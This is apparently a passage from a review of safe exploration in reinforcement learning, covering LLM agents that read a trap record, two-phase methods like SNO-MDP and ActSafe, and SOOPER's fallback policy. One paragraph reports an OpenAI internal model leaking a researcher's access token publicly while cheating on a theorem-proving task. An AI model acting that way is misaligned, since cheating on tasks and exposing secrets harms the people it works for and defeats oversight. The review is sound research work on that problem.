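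DeepSeek Flash rarely read the trap record. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini read it in a quarter to three quarters of episodes, and succeeded less often as a result. The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna played optimally when reading locked nothing, so general incompetence does not explain their results. They also understood the rule, but worked out the consequence only after reading the record, when they almost always gave up the change they had planned or attempted it while stating that it would fail.

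Zhang then added a one-sentence reminder to the rule, which cut how often these three models read the trap record by between a third and a half. Putting the same sentence on every record prevented most of these mistakes. Notes that named exactly what each record would lock did no better than this general reminder, which suggests that the models didn't lack the information. None of these reminders helped GPT-4o-mini, which is much older than the other two companies' current models and may not have been able to follow the rule.

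Time travel is an artificial setting, and these error rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would delete the wrong folder, a mistake its training text covers at length. The experiment is more like cases where the danger follows from a rule the agent has only just read. Milder examples occur in real computer tasks, where a download link may work only once or a wrong password may use up one of three permitted tries.

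Most benchmarks would miss this kind of error because, as Zhang points out, they assume that observing is safe. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a collection of 65,228 records for testing agents' decisions and related reading skills, is an example. When an agent in its simulated worlds has not yet seen enough to plan its way to the goal, every action that reveals an unseen place counts as right. That is sensible in a world without traps, but an agent that looks behind every door would get full marks, and the score could not show whether it would hesitate before going through a door that locks behind it.

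Other evidence also suggests that the agents' main weakness is in acting on what they know. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents moving through grid worlds described in text. They estimated an agent's beliefs about its situation by asking it and by examining the network's internal activity, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each action. The agents often represented the situation and the values of actions more reliably than their behaviour reflected.

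Okcu and colleagues also moved the opening part of an agent's written reasoning from one decision to another and forced the agent to choose immediately. Its choice followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the network's internal activity during the reasoning gave much less control over the choice. This may explain why Zhang's reminders worked best on each record, since a danger may have little effect if the agent does not mention it in its reasoning when it chooses. However, the grid-world study concerns decisions in general, not dangerous ones specifically.

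An agent could guard against this by predicting the result of every action before taking it. The agent in *Tiresias* (2026) does roughly this. Given an instruction, it proposes several courses of action, predicts how some of them would turn out and ranks them. Its plans and predictions were competitive with those of other methods on a benchmark built from 15 datasets in four domains. Predicting the results of more candidates makes it less likely to overlook a good one, but takes more computation. The plans have yet to be carried out in simulators or on real robots, so these results measure the quality of the predictions and plans, not the number of accidents they prevent. In Zhang's worlds, three of the models could already predict what would fail once they had read the trap record, but they needed to predict it earlier. An agent that always predicts before acting would do this, provided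 that its forecast included what reading would lock.

All this suggests that language-model agents already know about familiar dangers, but that making them safe still takes some trial and error. An agent seldom has to publish someone's password to learn that doing so is harmful. Yet TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Cancelling the token would not undo anything a stranger had already done with it. Developers are still uncertain when an agent will act on what it knows, and so far they have learned much of this by watching agents fail.

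OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from after training. When staff began to use a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Such failures matter more at this stage because a model in internal use is no longer in a sandbox and can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code.

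Some of this trial can happen on recorded data. Before a new model leaves the sandbox, OpenAI now replays records of its staff's past coding sessions to measure how the model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞. The model can choose a harmful command in a replay without putting anyone's files at risk, but the replays cover only the kinds of situation that arose in those sessions.

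## Exploring for safety first and for reward second

Developers who replay recorded sessions to a model before giving it real work learn about danger before they turn to the task. In two-phase methods, the agent itself learns in this order. During safety exploration, it takes actions to learn which states are safe. It begins reward exploration only after this phase is complete, looking for the highest-reward states among those it has certified as safe.

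### Signals, policies and phases

Papers describe three quite different designs as "separating" or "decoupling" safety from reward.

A designer can use a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps reward and cost as separate numbers. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue that this separation prevents reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through harmful behaviour. If collisions only reduced a delivery robot's reward, the robot could make up for one with a few extra deliveries. A separate limit on collisions prevents this, but it doesn't protect against harms that the cost doesn't measure.

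A designer can also separate the policies, so that one part of the system seeks reward and another keeps it safe. In *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a learner proposes actions without regard to safety, and a "guardian" replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. On 26 Atari games, it scored 45% higher on average than earlier methods that also mix recorded and new data. But the guardian starts with a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in every state, so the system explores only for reward and never has to learn what is unsafe.

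In a two-phase method, the agent has to measure safety before it starts to pursue reward. The method therefore needs separate signals for safety and reward, but it doesn't need a separate guardian.

### Why explore for safety first

When a rover knows neither the rewards nor the dangers, deciding whether to head for a promising cell means considering how much reward the cell offers, whether it is safe, and how many measurements it would take to certify the way there. Wachi and Sui use phases because the agent can ignore its uncertainty about safety once it has determined which region is safe. It can then explore optimistically for reward, as R-max does. Such exploration would send an unprotected rover towards the cliff, but a correctly certified set excludes the cliff.

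The other argument is that looking for reward doesn't by itself enlarge the safe region. Suppose the best cell in a rover's certified patch gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a hill ten cells beyond the edge gives 1. To certify the ground towards the hill, the rover has to take measurements at the edge of its patch, where cells give only 0.1. A rover that maximizes only the reward inside its patch has no incentive to go there. *ActSafe* (Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard exploration methods, including optimism and Thompson sampling, share this weakness. They explore to find reward, and the best policy may lie outside the region the agent can currently certify.

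### Two stages without a changing state

Two-phase exploration began with a simpler problem, in which the agent can try any certified option next. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the StageOpt algorithm for such problems. Its main example was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern can be painful and set back recovery.

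StageOpt certifies new options in the same way as SafeOpt but differs in how it chooses what to try next. SafeOpt pursues safety and reward together by always trying its most uncertain candidate, which works well only if the uncertainties for safety and reward are comparable. Suppose the uncertainty is 20 newtons for a patient's grip strength, which is the reward, and 2 points on a ten-point scale for discomfort, which is the safety measure. The larger number doesn't make grip strength more urgent to measure. StageOpt avoids the comparison by finishing its exploration for safety before it pursues reward. This also means that a physician could ask only about comfort during the first stage, without measuring grip strength.

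Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every option StageOpt tries is safe, that the first stage finds the reachable safe region in a finite number of trials, and that the second stage finds an option nearly as good as the best one in that region. The bound on the number of first-stage trials grows at least fourfold when the designer halves the permitted uncertainty.

StageOpt and SafeOpt were each tested on 30 random pairs of reward and safety functions, with 10 starting points for each pair and 100 trials per run. StageOpt ended its first stage when the safe region had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials. It enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good option sooner.

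They then used StageOpt in 564 trials over ten weeks with a patient who had lost the use of all four limbs. It never tried an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and from about the 400th its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from only one patient, and the method assumes that the patient's response does not change over the ten weeks.

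### How SNO-MDP explores

A physician can switch from any certified treatment to any other, but a rover has to drive between cells. Wachi and Sui extended the two-phase method to this case with the SNO-MDP algorithm. The agent models both safety and reward with Gaussian processes, which give it lower and upper bounds on each at every state.

The agent keeps track of two sets of states. The certified safe set is based on the lower bounds on safety and includes only states with a safe path there and back. The optimistic safe set applies the same rule to the upper bounds, so it contains the states that the agent might still be able to certify. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) had used the same pair of sets to stop an agent from wasting time on states that are almost certainly unsafe.

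In the earlier example with a 29-degree slope limit, a lower bound of −0.30 at one cell let the rover certify cells up to three away. Suppose the upper bound at that cell is −0.14. If the true value were that high, the rover could certify cells up to five away, so the cells four and five away are in the optimistic set but not yet in the certified set.

In the safety phase, the agent explores much as in Turchetta and colleagues' method. It repeatedly visits the most uncertain expander, a state certified as safe where a favourable measurement would certify at least one new state, until the uncertainty at every expander is below a set tolerance. It measures reward as well as safety along the way, so it starts the reward phase with a partial map of the rewards. In the reward phase it still measures both, but it chooses its next destination differently.

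In the reward phase, the agent stops enlarging the certified set and plans for reward inside it. It assumes that each state's reward equals the upper bound of its estimate, and updates the estimates as it goes. Suppose the estimated reward is 0.60 ± 0.05 in one cell and 0.40 ± 0.30 in another. Their upper bounds are 0.65 and 0.70, so the agent tries the second cell. If the reward there turns out to be 0.40, the upper bound falls and the agent switches to the first cell. It loses a little reward by trying the second cell but stays safe, since both cells are certified.

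Like Turchetta and colleagues' method, SNO-MDP does not cover actions with random results, such as driving a rover whose wheels slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the two sets to environments with such actions. It adds a state only if the agent can both reach it and return safely despite the randomness.

### Stopping the safety phase early

If the tolerance is small, the agent can spend a long time checking the safety of areas it will never need. For example, a rover gains nothing by certifying a distant plain if the best reward is next to its landing site. Wachi and Sui therefore added a test called ES² (Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety), which the agent runs during the safety phase.

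The agent builds a hypothetical world from all the states in the optimistic set. It gives each uncertified state the highest reward that fits its data and each certified state the lowest, which makes leaving the certified set look as attractive as it could be. The agent then computes the best plan for this world. If the plan stays inside the certified set from every starting state in that set, further exploration for safety has little to offer, and the agent stops it.

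Suppose a rover stands at the edge of its certified set, and its discount factor is 0.9. If it turns back, it can cross a cell that pays at least 0.5 and then stay on one that pays at least 0.8 per step. This is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 7.7

A cell just outside the set might give a reward as high as 0.9, so staying there could be worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The imagined plan therefore leaves the set, and the rover continues its safety exploration. If later measurements show that the cell's reward is at most 0.7, staying there is worth at most 7, and the plan stays inside the set. The rover can stop this exploration once the plan no longer crosses any part of the set's edge.

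ES² is still cautious about stopping, because it assumes that every state in the optimistic set is safe. A variant, P-ES², also accounts for how likely each state is to be safe. If the outside cell might give a reward of 0.8, ES² values it at 8 and continues exploring. If the cell has only a 90% chance of being safe, P-ES² values it at no more than 7.2 and stops. P-ES² does not guarantee near-optimal reward, because the rover may give up on a cell that was both safe and better.

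Stopping early may also make the agent miss the best state. In the reward phase, the agent considers only the states that the imagined plan leads to. Suppose the reward is between 0.5 and 0.7 in one certified cell and between 0.2 and 1 in a neighbouring one. The imagined plan uses the lower figures, so it goes to the first cell, and the agent may then never consider the second, even if its true reward is 0.9. One step in the proof for ES² seems to assume that this never excludes the best state. The loss should be small if the agent has already measured the rewards well.

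### What SNO-MDP guarantees, and how it performed

The main safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every state the agent visits across both phases is safe. It also shows that the safety phase ends in finite time, with a certified set that contains everything an agent could certify to within the chosen tolerance.

The bound on the length of the safety phase is proportional to the number of states that can be certified times the distance across the environment, divided by the square of the tolerance. Doubling a map's length and width quadruples the number of cells and doubles the distance across it, so the bound grows at least eightfold.

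Another theorem bounds the number of steps on which the agent's policy is not close to the best safe one. This bound is the same as the one for the safety phase, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any reward while the agent explores for safety, and a rover could earn almost none for months.

Wachi and Sui tested the algorithm on a 40-by-30 grid of real Martian terrain with a slope limit of 25 degrees and randomly generated rewards. The table gives the total reward as a share of what an agent would earn if it knew all the rewards and slopes from the start.

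| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, which pursues both aims at once | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP, which explores only for safety | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action. With early stopping, the two-phase method, SNO-MDP, earned more reward than the older SafeExpOpt-MDP, but it earned less without early stopping. SafeExpOpt-MDP seeks reward from the start but has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. In another test, on randomly generated 20-by-20 grids, SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes stayed at a spot with mediocre reward because it had not enlarged its safe region enough, while SNO-MDP reached the best reward after it switched from exploring for safety to seeking reward.

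These results support ending the safety phase as soon as more safety exploration would not lead to more reward. They don't show that an agent should map the whole safe region first. The evidence is limited to small grids, and in both tests Wachi and Sui set the width of the confidence intervals by a rule of thumb rather than by the formula in their theorems.

### A version that computes faster

SNO-MDP's Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. An update with 300 measurements takes 216 times as much computation as one with 50. Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps the two phases but replaces the Gaussian processes with their weighted average of nearby measurements.

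For each cell, the agent stores a few running totals, such as the weighted sum of nearby measurements and the sum of their weights. A new measurement changes the totals only for cells within a fixed distance. The agent never revisits old data, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

The safety phase also has a simple bound. Let D be the longest of the shortest certified paths between two states, |S| the number of states, and N the number of measurements that make a state's estimate precise enough. The phase then lasts at most

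D × |S| × N steps

The agent never needs to choose a state as its destination more than N times, because by then the estimate there is precise enough. There are |S| possible destinations, and each trip takes at most D steps.

On an open 20-by-20 grid, the longest trip is from one corner to the opposite one, so D is 38 and |S| is 400. If N is 10, the bound is

38 × 400 × 10 = 152,000 steps

With Murali and colleagues' settings, 10 measurements reduce the possible error at a cell to about 0.14. Reducing it to 0.10 takes almost 100, which would raise the bound to about 1.5 million steps.

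The error also weakens the guarantee on the final policy, because the theorem allows a loss of up to twice the error on every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error is 0.14, the policy could lose 0.28 per step, which is a lot for a policy that counts as near-optimal.

In practice the safety phase should end long before it reaches the bound, because each measurement also improves the estimates for neighbouring cells. Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain where about one cell in six was too steep.

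| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, safety phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.98 | 0.57 |

The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as SNO-MDP. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so this can't be a correct count of cells, which makes the comparison of how much ground each method certified unreliable. A single violation is weak evidence of which method is safer. Murali and colleagues also had to change SNO-MDP's published settings to reproduce its earlier results, and different settings might have changed the comparison.

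They acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP needs more steps to enlarge its safe set. For a real rover, that could matter more than computing time. The rover in the earlier example takes 16.6 minutes to drive 20 metres, or about 50 seconds per metre, so saving ten seconds of computing would not make up for one extra metre of driving. The saving is more useful on a slow onboard computer, or in a long run where the Gaussian process needs more and more computation.

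### Larger and continuous problems

ActSafe certifies policies rather than individual states, because the positions and speeds of a robot arm or a car vary continuously and an agent cannot list every state. A policy is safe if the expected total cost of an episode stays within a budget. The agent begins with at least one policy known to be safe and learns a model of how its actions affect the world.

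At any time, several versions of the model fit the data. ActSafe accepts only policies that stay within budget under the worst of them. Suppose the budget is 25 and two versions remain. One policy would cost 12 under the first and 24 under the second, so ActSafe accepts it. Another would cost 5 under the first and 30 under the second, so ActSafe rejects it, although its average cost is slightly lower.

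During the safety phase, the agent chooses the accepted policy whose results it is least able to predict. The data from running it make the model more precise, so policies that looked too risky may then pass the test. If the predicted range of costs for the rejected policy narrows to between 5 and 20, the agent can use it. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to pursuing reward under the same safety test.

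As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within budget and that the agent finds a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. Their bound on that number is far too large to use for planning. It grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. In their experiments, they chose the length of the safety phase themselves.

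On two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without breaking any safety limits. A version that planned using only its best single estimate of the model broke the limits, which shows that planning for the worst case was necessary. The agent that planned for the worst case ended with a lower reward than the unsafe agents.

For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, ActSafe uses a group of neural networks as its model. Untrained networks can't predict danger, so As and colleagues first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, which they compare to practice under supervision. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, but in Safety Gym they amount to about 200 full episodes. The low rate of unsafe behaviour afterwards therefore doesn't mean that the agent learned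 about danger without encountering it.

The best evidence for a separate exploration phase comes from tasks where the agent gets no reward until it reaches its goal. In three such tasks, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded its safety budget only once. An agent that has never received a reward doesn't know where to find one, but it can still explore where it is uncertain. On a similar version of the cart task, ActSafe also did better than an agent that received a bonus for uncertainty on top of its reward.

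### Exploring before there is a reward

Sometimes the agent has to explore before anyone has decided what it should do. The operator of a mobile phone network, for example, may care about speed today and power use next month, and may not want to explore again for each new goal. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) ask how much longer such exploration takes when it also has to be safe.

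The agent knows a baseline policy that is safe with some room to spare, such as the rules that already run the network. It follows this policy until its model is accurate enough to assess other policies. It then tries the policy it is most uncertain about among those whose estimated cost, plus the largest possible error in that estimate, is within the safety limit. It repeats this until the remaining uncertainty is small. After that, it can work out a near-optimal safe policy for any reward, and even for a new safety limit, without exploring further.

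In problems with a finite number of states and actions, the required number of episodes without any safety limit is roughly proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss of reward. With safe exploration it is roughly proportional to

(1/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

Here Δ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy, and κ is the same gap for the baseline policy. Costs are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. If ε is 0.01, Δ is 0.5 and κ is 0.1, the first expression is 10,000 and the second is 40,400, so safety makes exploration about four times as long. Nearly all of the increase comes from Δ. If Δ were 0.1, exploration would take about a hundred times as long. The phrase "nearly no additional" in the title is therefore accurate when the limit leaves plenty of room, but misleading when it is tight.

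Huang and colleagues can achieve this because their limit applies to the expected cost of an episode. Suppose the limit is 0.2, the baseline policy costs 0.1 and an unfamiliar policy costs 0.5. The agent can use the unfamiliar policy in a quarter of its episodes, chosen at random, because

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2

Mixing in the unfamiliar policy for a quarter of the episodes still allows the agent to learn about it, but learning as much takes about four times as many episodes. In this work, "zero violations" during exploration means that the average cost never exceeds the limit. A limit on every state rules out such mixing, since a rover can't cross a forbidden ravine even in a quarter of its runs.

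*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) studies exploration without reward when each step has its own safety limit. The agent receives only noisy measurements of safety, and the method is designed to keep the total excess over these limits small, not to prevent every violation.

### What the order changes

The safety guarantee comes from entering only certified states. An agent can follow this rule while pursuing safety and reward at once, so exploring for safety first does not in itself make it safer. In Wachi and Sui's experiments, every method avoided unsafe actions, whether or not it explored for safety first. The order does affect how much reward the agent earns and when.

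A full safety phase could add risk if the designer's assumptions are slightly wrong. Expanders tend to lie near the boundary of the certified set, and the safety phase sends the agent to one after another. An agent that explored only the small part of the set it needed would test the assumptions in fewer places. But the break between phases gives people a natural point at which to inspect the certified set, before the agent has any incentive to use all of it.

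Whether the agent recovers the reward it loses by exploring for safety first depends on how long it will work afterwards. Suppose safety exploration yields 0.5 less reward per step than settling on the best cell already certified, and the larger safe region later adds 0.1 per step. A safety phase of 152,000 steps would lose 76,000 in reward, and the agent would need another 760,000 steps to recover it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes this criticism of ActSafe, and Wendl and colleagues also object that performance during such a phase can be arbitrarily poor.

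*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* offers a compromise called GoOSE, in which the task determines what the agent explores. As *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes it, an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety proposes an option. If GoOSE has certified the option as safe, the agent tries it. If not, the agent takes measurements at certified points that could show whether the option is safe, until it can certify the option or rule it out. A rover using this method would certify a path to a promising hill without exploring the rest of the plain.

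That saves time when the rover has one task. If its operators often choose new targets, the rover has to stop and explore for each one, whereas a rover that has already certified the whole plain as safe can set off at once.

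## Exploring for safety and reward together

A two-phase agent may certify the safety of states that its task never needs, and it has no guarantee of any reward until the safety phase ends. ActSafe's guarantee covers simple regret, which compares only the final policy with the best one. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per episode, and an agent earns nothing during 1,000 episodes of safety exploration and 0.99 in each of the next 1,000. Its simple regret is 0.01, but its cumulative regret, which adds up the loss from every episode, is 1,010.

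Wendl and colleagues add that an agent in a safety phase has to train a policy that only explores, and then needs another for the task. In their algorithm, SOOPER, the agent works on the task from the first episode and learns about safety as it goes.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

SOOPER starts with a cautious prior policy that the designer has good reason to believe is safe. The designer can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data, with extra caution to allow for errors in either. For a race car, the policy might drive slowly and steer wide of every obstacle.

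The agent also learns a model of what its actions do, including how uncertain each prediction is. The expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget d. Before taking the action that its learned policy proposes, the agent checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic forecast < d

The cost so far is the discounted total for the t steps already taken. The forecast is the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. To make the forecast pessimistic, the agent adds a penalty at each step proportional to the model's uncertainty there. If the inequality holds, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action.

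Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 0.9, and a car has taken five steps at a discounted cost of 4. Its learned policy proposes driving through a gap between two tyres. The model predicts a further cost of 8 if the car enters the gap and then drives cautiously, and the uncertainty penalty adds 4. Since γ⁵ is about 0.59, the sum is

4 + 0.59 × (8 + 4) ≈ 11.1

This is over budget, so the prior policy takes over and steers around the tyres. Later runs nearby make the model more certain about the gap. If the penalty falls to 1.5, the sum becomes

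4 + 0.59 × (8 + 1.5) ≈ 9.6

The car can now enter the gap, although it has never tried it before.

The rule keeps the agent safe because, after any action it accepts, the agent can hand control to the prior policy and finish the episode within the budget. This resembles returnability, except that the agent keeps a way back to safe behaviour rather than to a safe place. The agent can therefore take actions that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy could recover from them within the budget.

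### One objective for both aims

The agent trains its policy on imagined runs generated by its model. Each run ends when the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would go on to earn. If that estimate is 3 and another safe route would earn 5, the agent learns to take the other route. If no route beats the prior policy, the agent loses no reward by handing over. Because the budget determines where the imagined runs end, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy without an adjustable penalty.

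When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high on two simulated tasks. With the early endings in place, the prior policy had to take over less often as training went on.

To make the agent explore, SOOPER adds a bonus to the reward at each step:

reward + (λ₁ + λ₂) × uncertainty

The weight λ₁ is for finding better behaviour among the policies that already pass the safety check, and λ₂ is for enlarging that group. Both multiply the same uncertainty, so in practice they form a single bonus with weight λ₁ + λ₂. The table shows how an agent would rank three routes if this sum were 2.

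| Route | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Promising | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Poor | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The agent tries the promising route. If the route's uncertainty then falls to 0.3 and its predicted reward stays at 9, its score drops to 9.6 and the agent returns to the familiar route. The agent doesn't try the poor route, whereas an agent exploring only for safety would rate the promising and poor routes equally.

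The designer has to choose the size of the bonus. In a task where the agent swings up a pole attached to a cart, a small bonus did not enlarge the safe region enough, while a large one made the agent explore for too long and lose reward.

### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The regret theorem states that cumulative regret over N episodes grows at most in proportion to

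Γ^(7/2) × √N

Here Γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the data from those episodes could reveal about the environment. If Γ stayed constant, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 would multiply the bound by ten, so the bound on the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth of its earlier value. But Γ also grows with N, and doubling Γ multiplies the bound by about 11. The bound guarantees that the average loss shrinks towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which requires a very smooth environment.

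Both theorems rely on several assumptions:

- The prior policy stays within budget in every environment that the agent considers possible at the start.
- The designer knows Lipschitz constants for the environment's behaviour, the rewards and the costs, as well as a bound on the norm of the function that describes the environment's behaviour.
- Random disturbances are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution.
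- The best safe policy costs at least slightly less than the budget.

The bound on the norm is the same kind of constant that nobody could calculate for SafeOpt. The experiments use a group of neural networks as the model, and the designer chooses the size of the uncertainty penalty. The experiments therefore test the method's main ideas but don't meet the theorems' exact conditions.

The safety theorem covers only the average cost. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on individual states to future work, along with agents that learn in one long run and cannot restart.

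### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. The prior policies learned under slightly wrong physics. For example, the race car's training simulator did not model how the tyres interact with the ground. The agents then continued learning under the correct physics.

SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. The other methods included SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and two standard methods with no safety guarantee during learning.

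In another test, the prior policy came from two million recorded steps of a Safety Gym navigation task. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods. But those steps amount to 2,000 full episodes, and the results exclude any unsafe steps taken while collecting them.

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled car that makes 60 control decisions per second, with delays in its steering and position measurements. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Collisions were measured by the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counted much more towards the safety limit than a light touch. On average over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy trained in a simulator and stayed within the safety limit throughout training. It also improved safely on a prior policy learned from 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving.

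A prior policy can help the agent learn as well as keep it safe. In one navigation task, the prior policy had learned to reach a goal with a radius of 0.3, and the agent then had to reach one with a radius of 0.15. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even when they could fall back on the prior policy. An agent that started from the prior policy and braked when in danger stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

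Relying on a prior policy also reduces the agent's reward when the forecast is too pessimistic, because the cautious prior policy takes over even though the learned one would have been safe. This happens less often as the model improves.

### Exploring only towards the goal

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) had earlier found another way to avoid certifying places the task doesn't need. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, they compare their agent to a tightrope walker who prepares for a high rope by practising on one a few feet off the ground. If the walker moves the same way on both ropes, practice on the low one shows what would happen on the high one.

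Their algorithm, ASE, starts with a set of safe actions and a list of analogies, which give a limit on how much the results of any two actions can differ. The agent knows the rewards, and it knows which actions are immediately harmful. It doesn't know where its actions lead, so it can't tell which harmless-looking action will leave it with only harmful options. It then works as follows:

1. The agent computes the best plan under the most favourable assumptions that fit its data.
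2. If it can show that everything the plan might lead to is safe, it follows the plan.
3. Otherwise, it looks for actions in the plan that lie just outside its safe set. It practises safe actions that are analogous to them and to the way back.
4. It enlarges the safe set where the data allow, and plans again.

A rover whose goal is a hill to the north would practise on slopes like those on the way there and ignore the rest of the plain.

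With high probability, the agent never takes a harmful action, however long it runs. It also does clearly worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. To prove this, Roderick and colleagues assume that the safe set always contains close analogues for the actions needed to return from a new place, and that the agent knows a minimum probability for every possible outcome. If that minimum is 5%, the chance of not seeing a given possible outcome in 100 trials is at most 0.6%.

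Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by danger and on a simple platform game. ASE never reached a dangerous state, whereas ordinary R-max reached an average of 5,016 on the grid. ASE also took far fewer poor steps than a version of itself that enlarged the safe set in every direction. Because the two versions are otherwise similar, this is good evidence that aiming safety exploration at the task saves effort. However, the agent knew all the rewards in advance, and a rover that doesn't know where the best site is can't aim its exploration as well.

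An agent that has to discover the rewards must decide whether to use its next trial to learn about reward or about safety. StageOpt learns about them in separate stages, so it doesn't have to compare the two. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) measures both in units of information so that they can be compared.

The algorithm measures uncertainty about a setting's safety as entropy in nats, which is 0.69 for a setting with a 50% chance of being unsafe and 0.06 for one with a 1% chance. For each certified setting, it estimates how much a trial there would reduce this uncertainty at the setting where the reduction would be largest, and how much the trial would reveal about the best achievable reward. It then chooses the trial with the largest single estimate of either kind.

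Suppose a trial at the edge of the certified set would reduce the uncertainty about a neighbouring setting from 0.69 to 0.40, an information gain of 0.29, while a trial in the middle would gain 0.15 about the best reward. The algorithm chooses the edge because the gain is larger. Once a trial at the edge would gain only 0.05, the algorithm chooses the middle.

The algorithm can therefore find a good setting before it has mapped the whole safe region. But it gives weight to information about the safety of any setting, even one that is very unlikely to be the best. Bottero and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually certifies the whole safe region it can reach. Over a long enough run, it may explore as widely as a method with a separate safety phase.

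### Exploration as a minimum requirement

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) replaces SOOPER's bonus with a minimum level of uncertainty. In each episode, its algorithm, SBSRL, considers the safe policies expected to encounter at least that much uncertainty and looks for the one with the highest predicted reward.

| Policy | Predicted reward | Total uncertainty | Score with a bonus of 2 × uncertainty |
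|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 2.5 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 16 |

An agent with the bonus would choose C and give up most of the reward. SBSRL chooses B, which meets the minimum uncertainty and gives up only a little reward. If A had an uncertainty of 2.1, SBSRL would choose A and lose no reward. Exploration stops when no safe policy meets the minimum, because the agent can then predict the results of every safe policy fairly accurately.

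Like ActSafe, SBSRL accepts only policies that stay within the budget in several possible versions of the environment, but it also requires a small margin. The proof requires enough versions for at least one to be close to the real environment, which can be a very large number. The experiments used 30 versions with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. They also used a tuned exploration minimum, because the value in the theorem is hard to estimate.

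SBSRL guarantees with high probability that every episode stays within the budget on average, and that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent can safely reach. Like ActSafe but unlike SOOPER, it does not guarantee any level of reward during learning.

On a pendulum task, SBSRL approached the best policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which spent their first three or five episodes only exploring. On five larger simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, SBSRL stayed within the safety limit and earned more reward than SOOPER. Both algorithms started from the same recorded data, and several of SOOPER's creators also worked on SBSRL, so poor configuration is unlikely to explain SOOPER's lower reward.

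SBSRL also improved on its starting policy with the real race car, over three runs of 75 episodes. It stayed within a budget that allowed light contact with the tyres.

### A separate policy on guard

Some systems run two policies at once, one to seek reward and one to guard against unsafe actions. Cai and colleagues use a guard that enforces a fixed rule, and they prove that the learner's value estimates converge to the best values achievable with the actions the rule permits. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, each full update in the theoretical version of their method reduces the largest error in these estimates by at least 10%.

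This theorem is about reward, and safety depends entirely on the rule. The system cannot correct a rule that permits a dangerous action, and if the rule forbids a harmless action, the agent never learns how much reward that action would bring.

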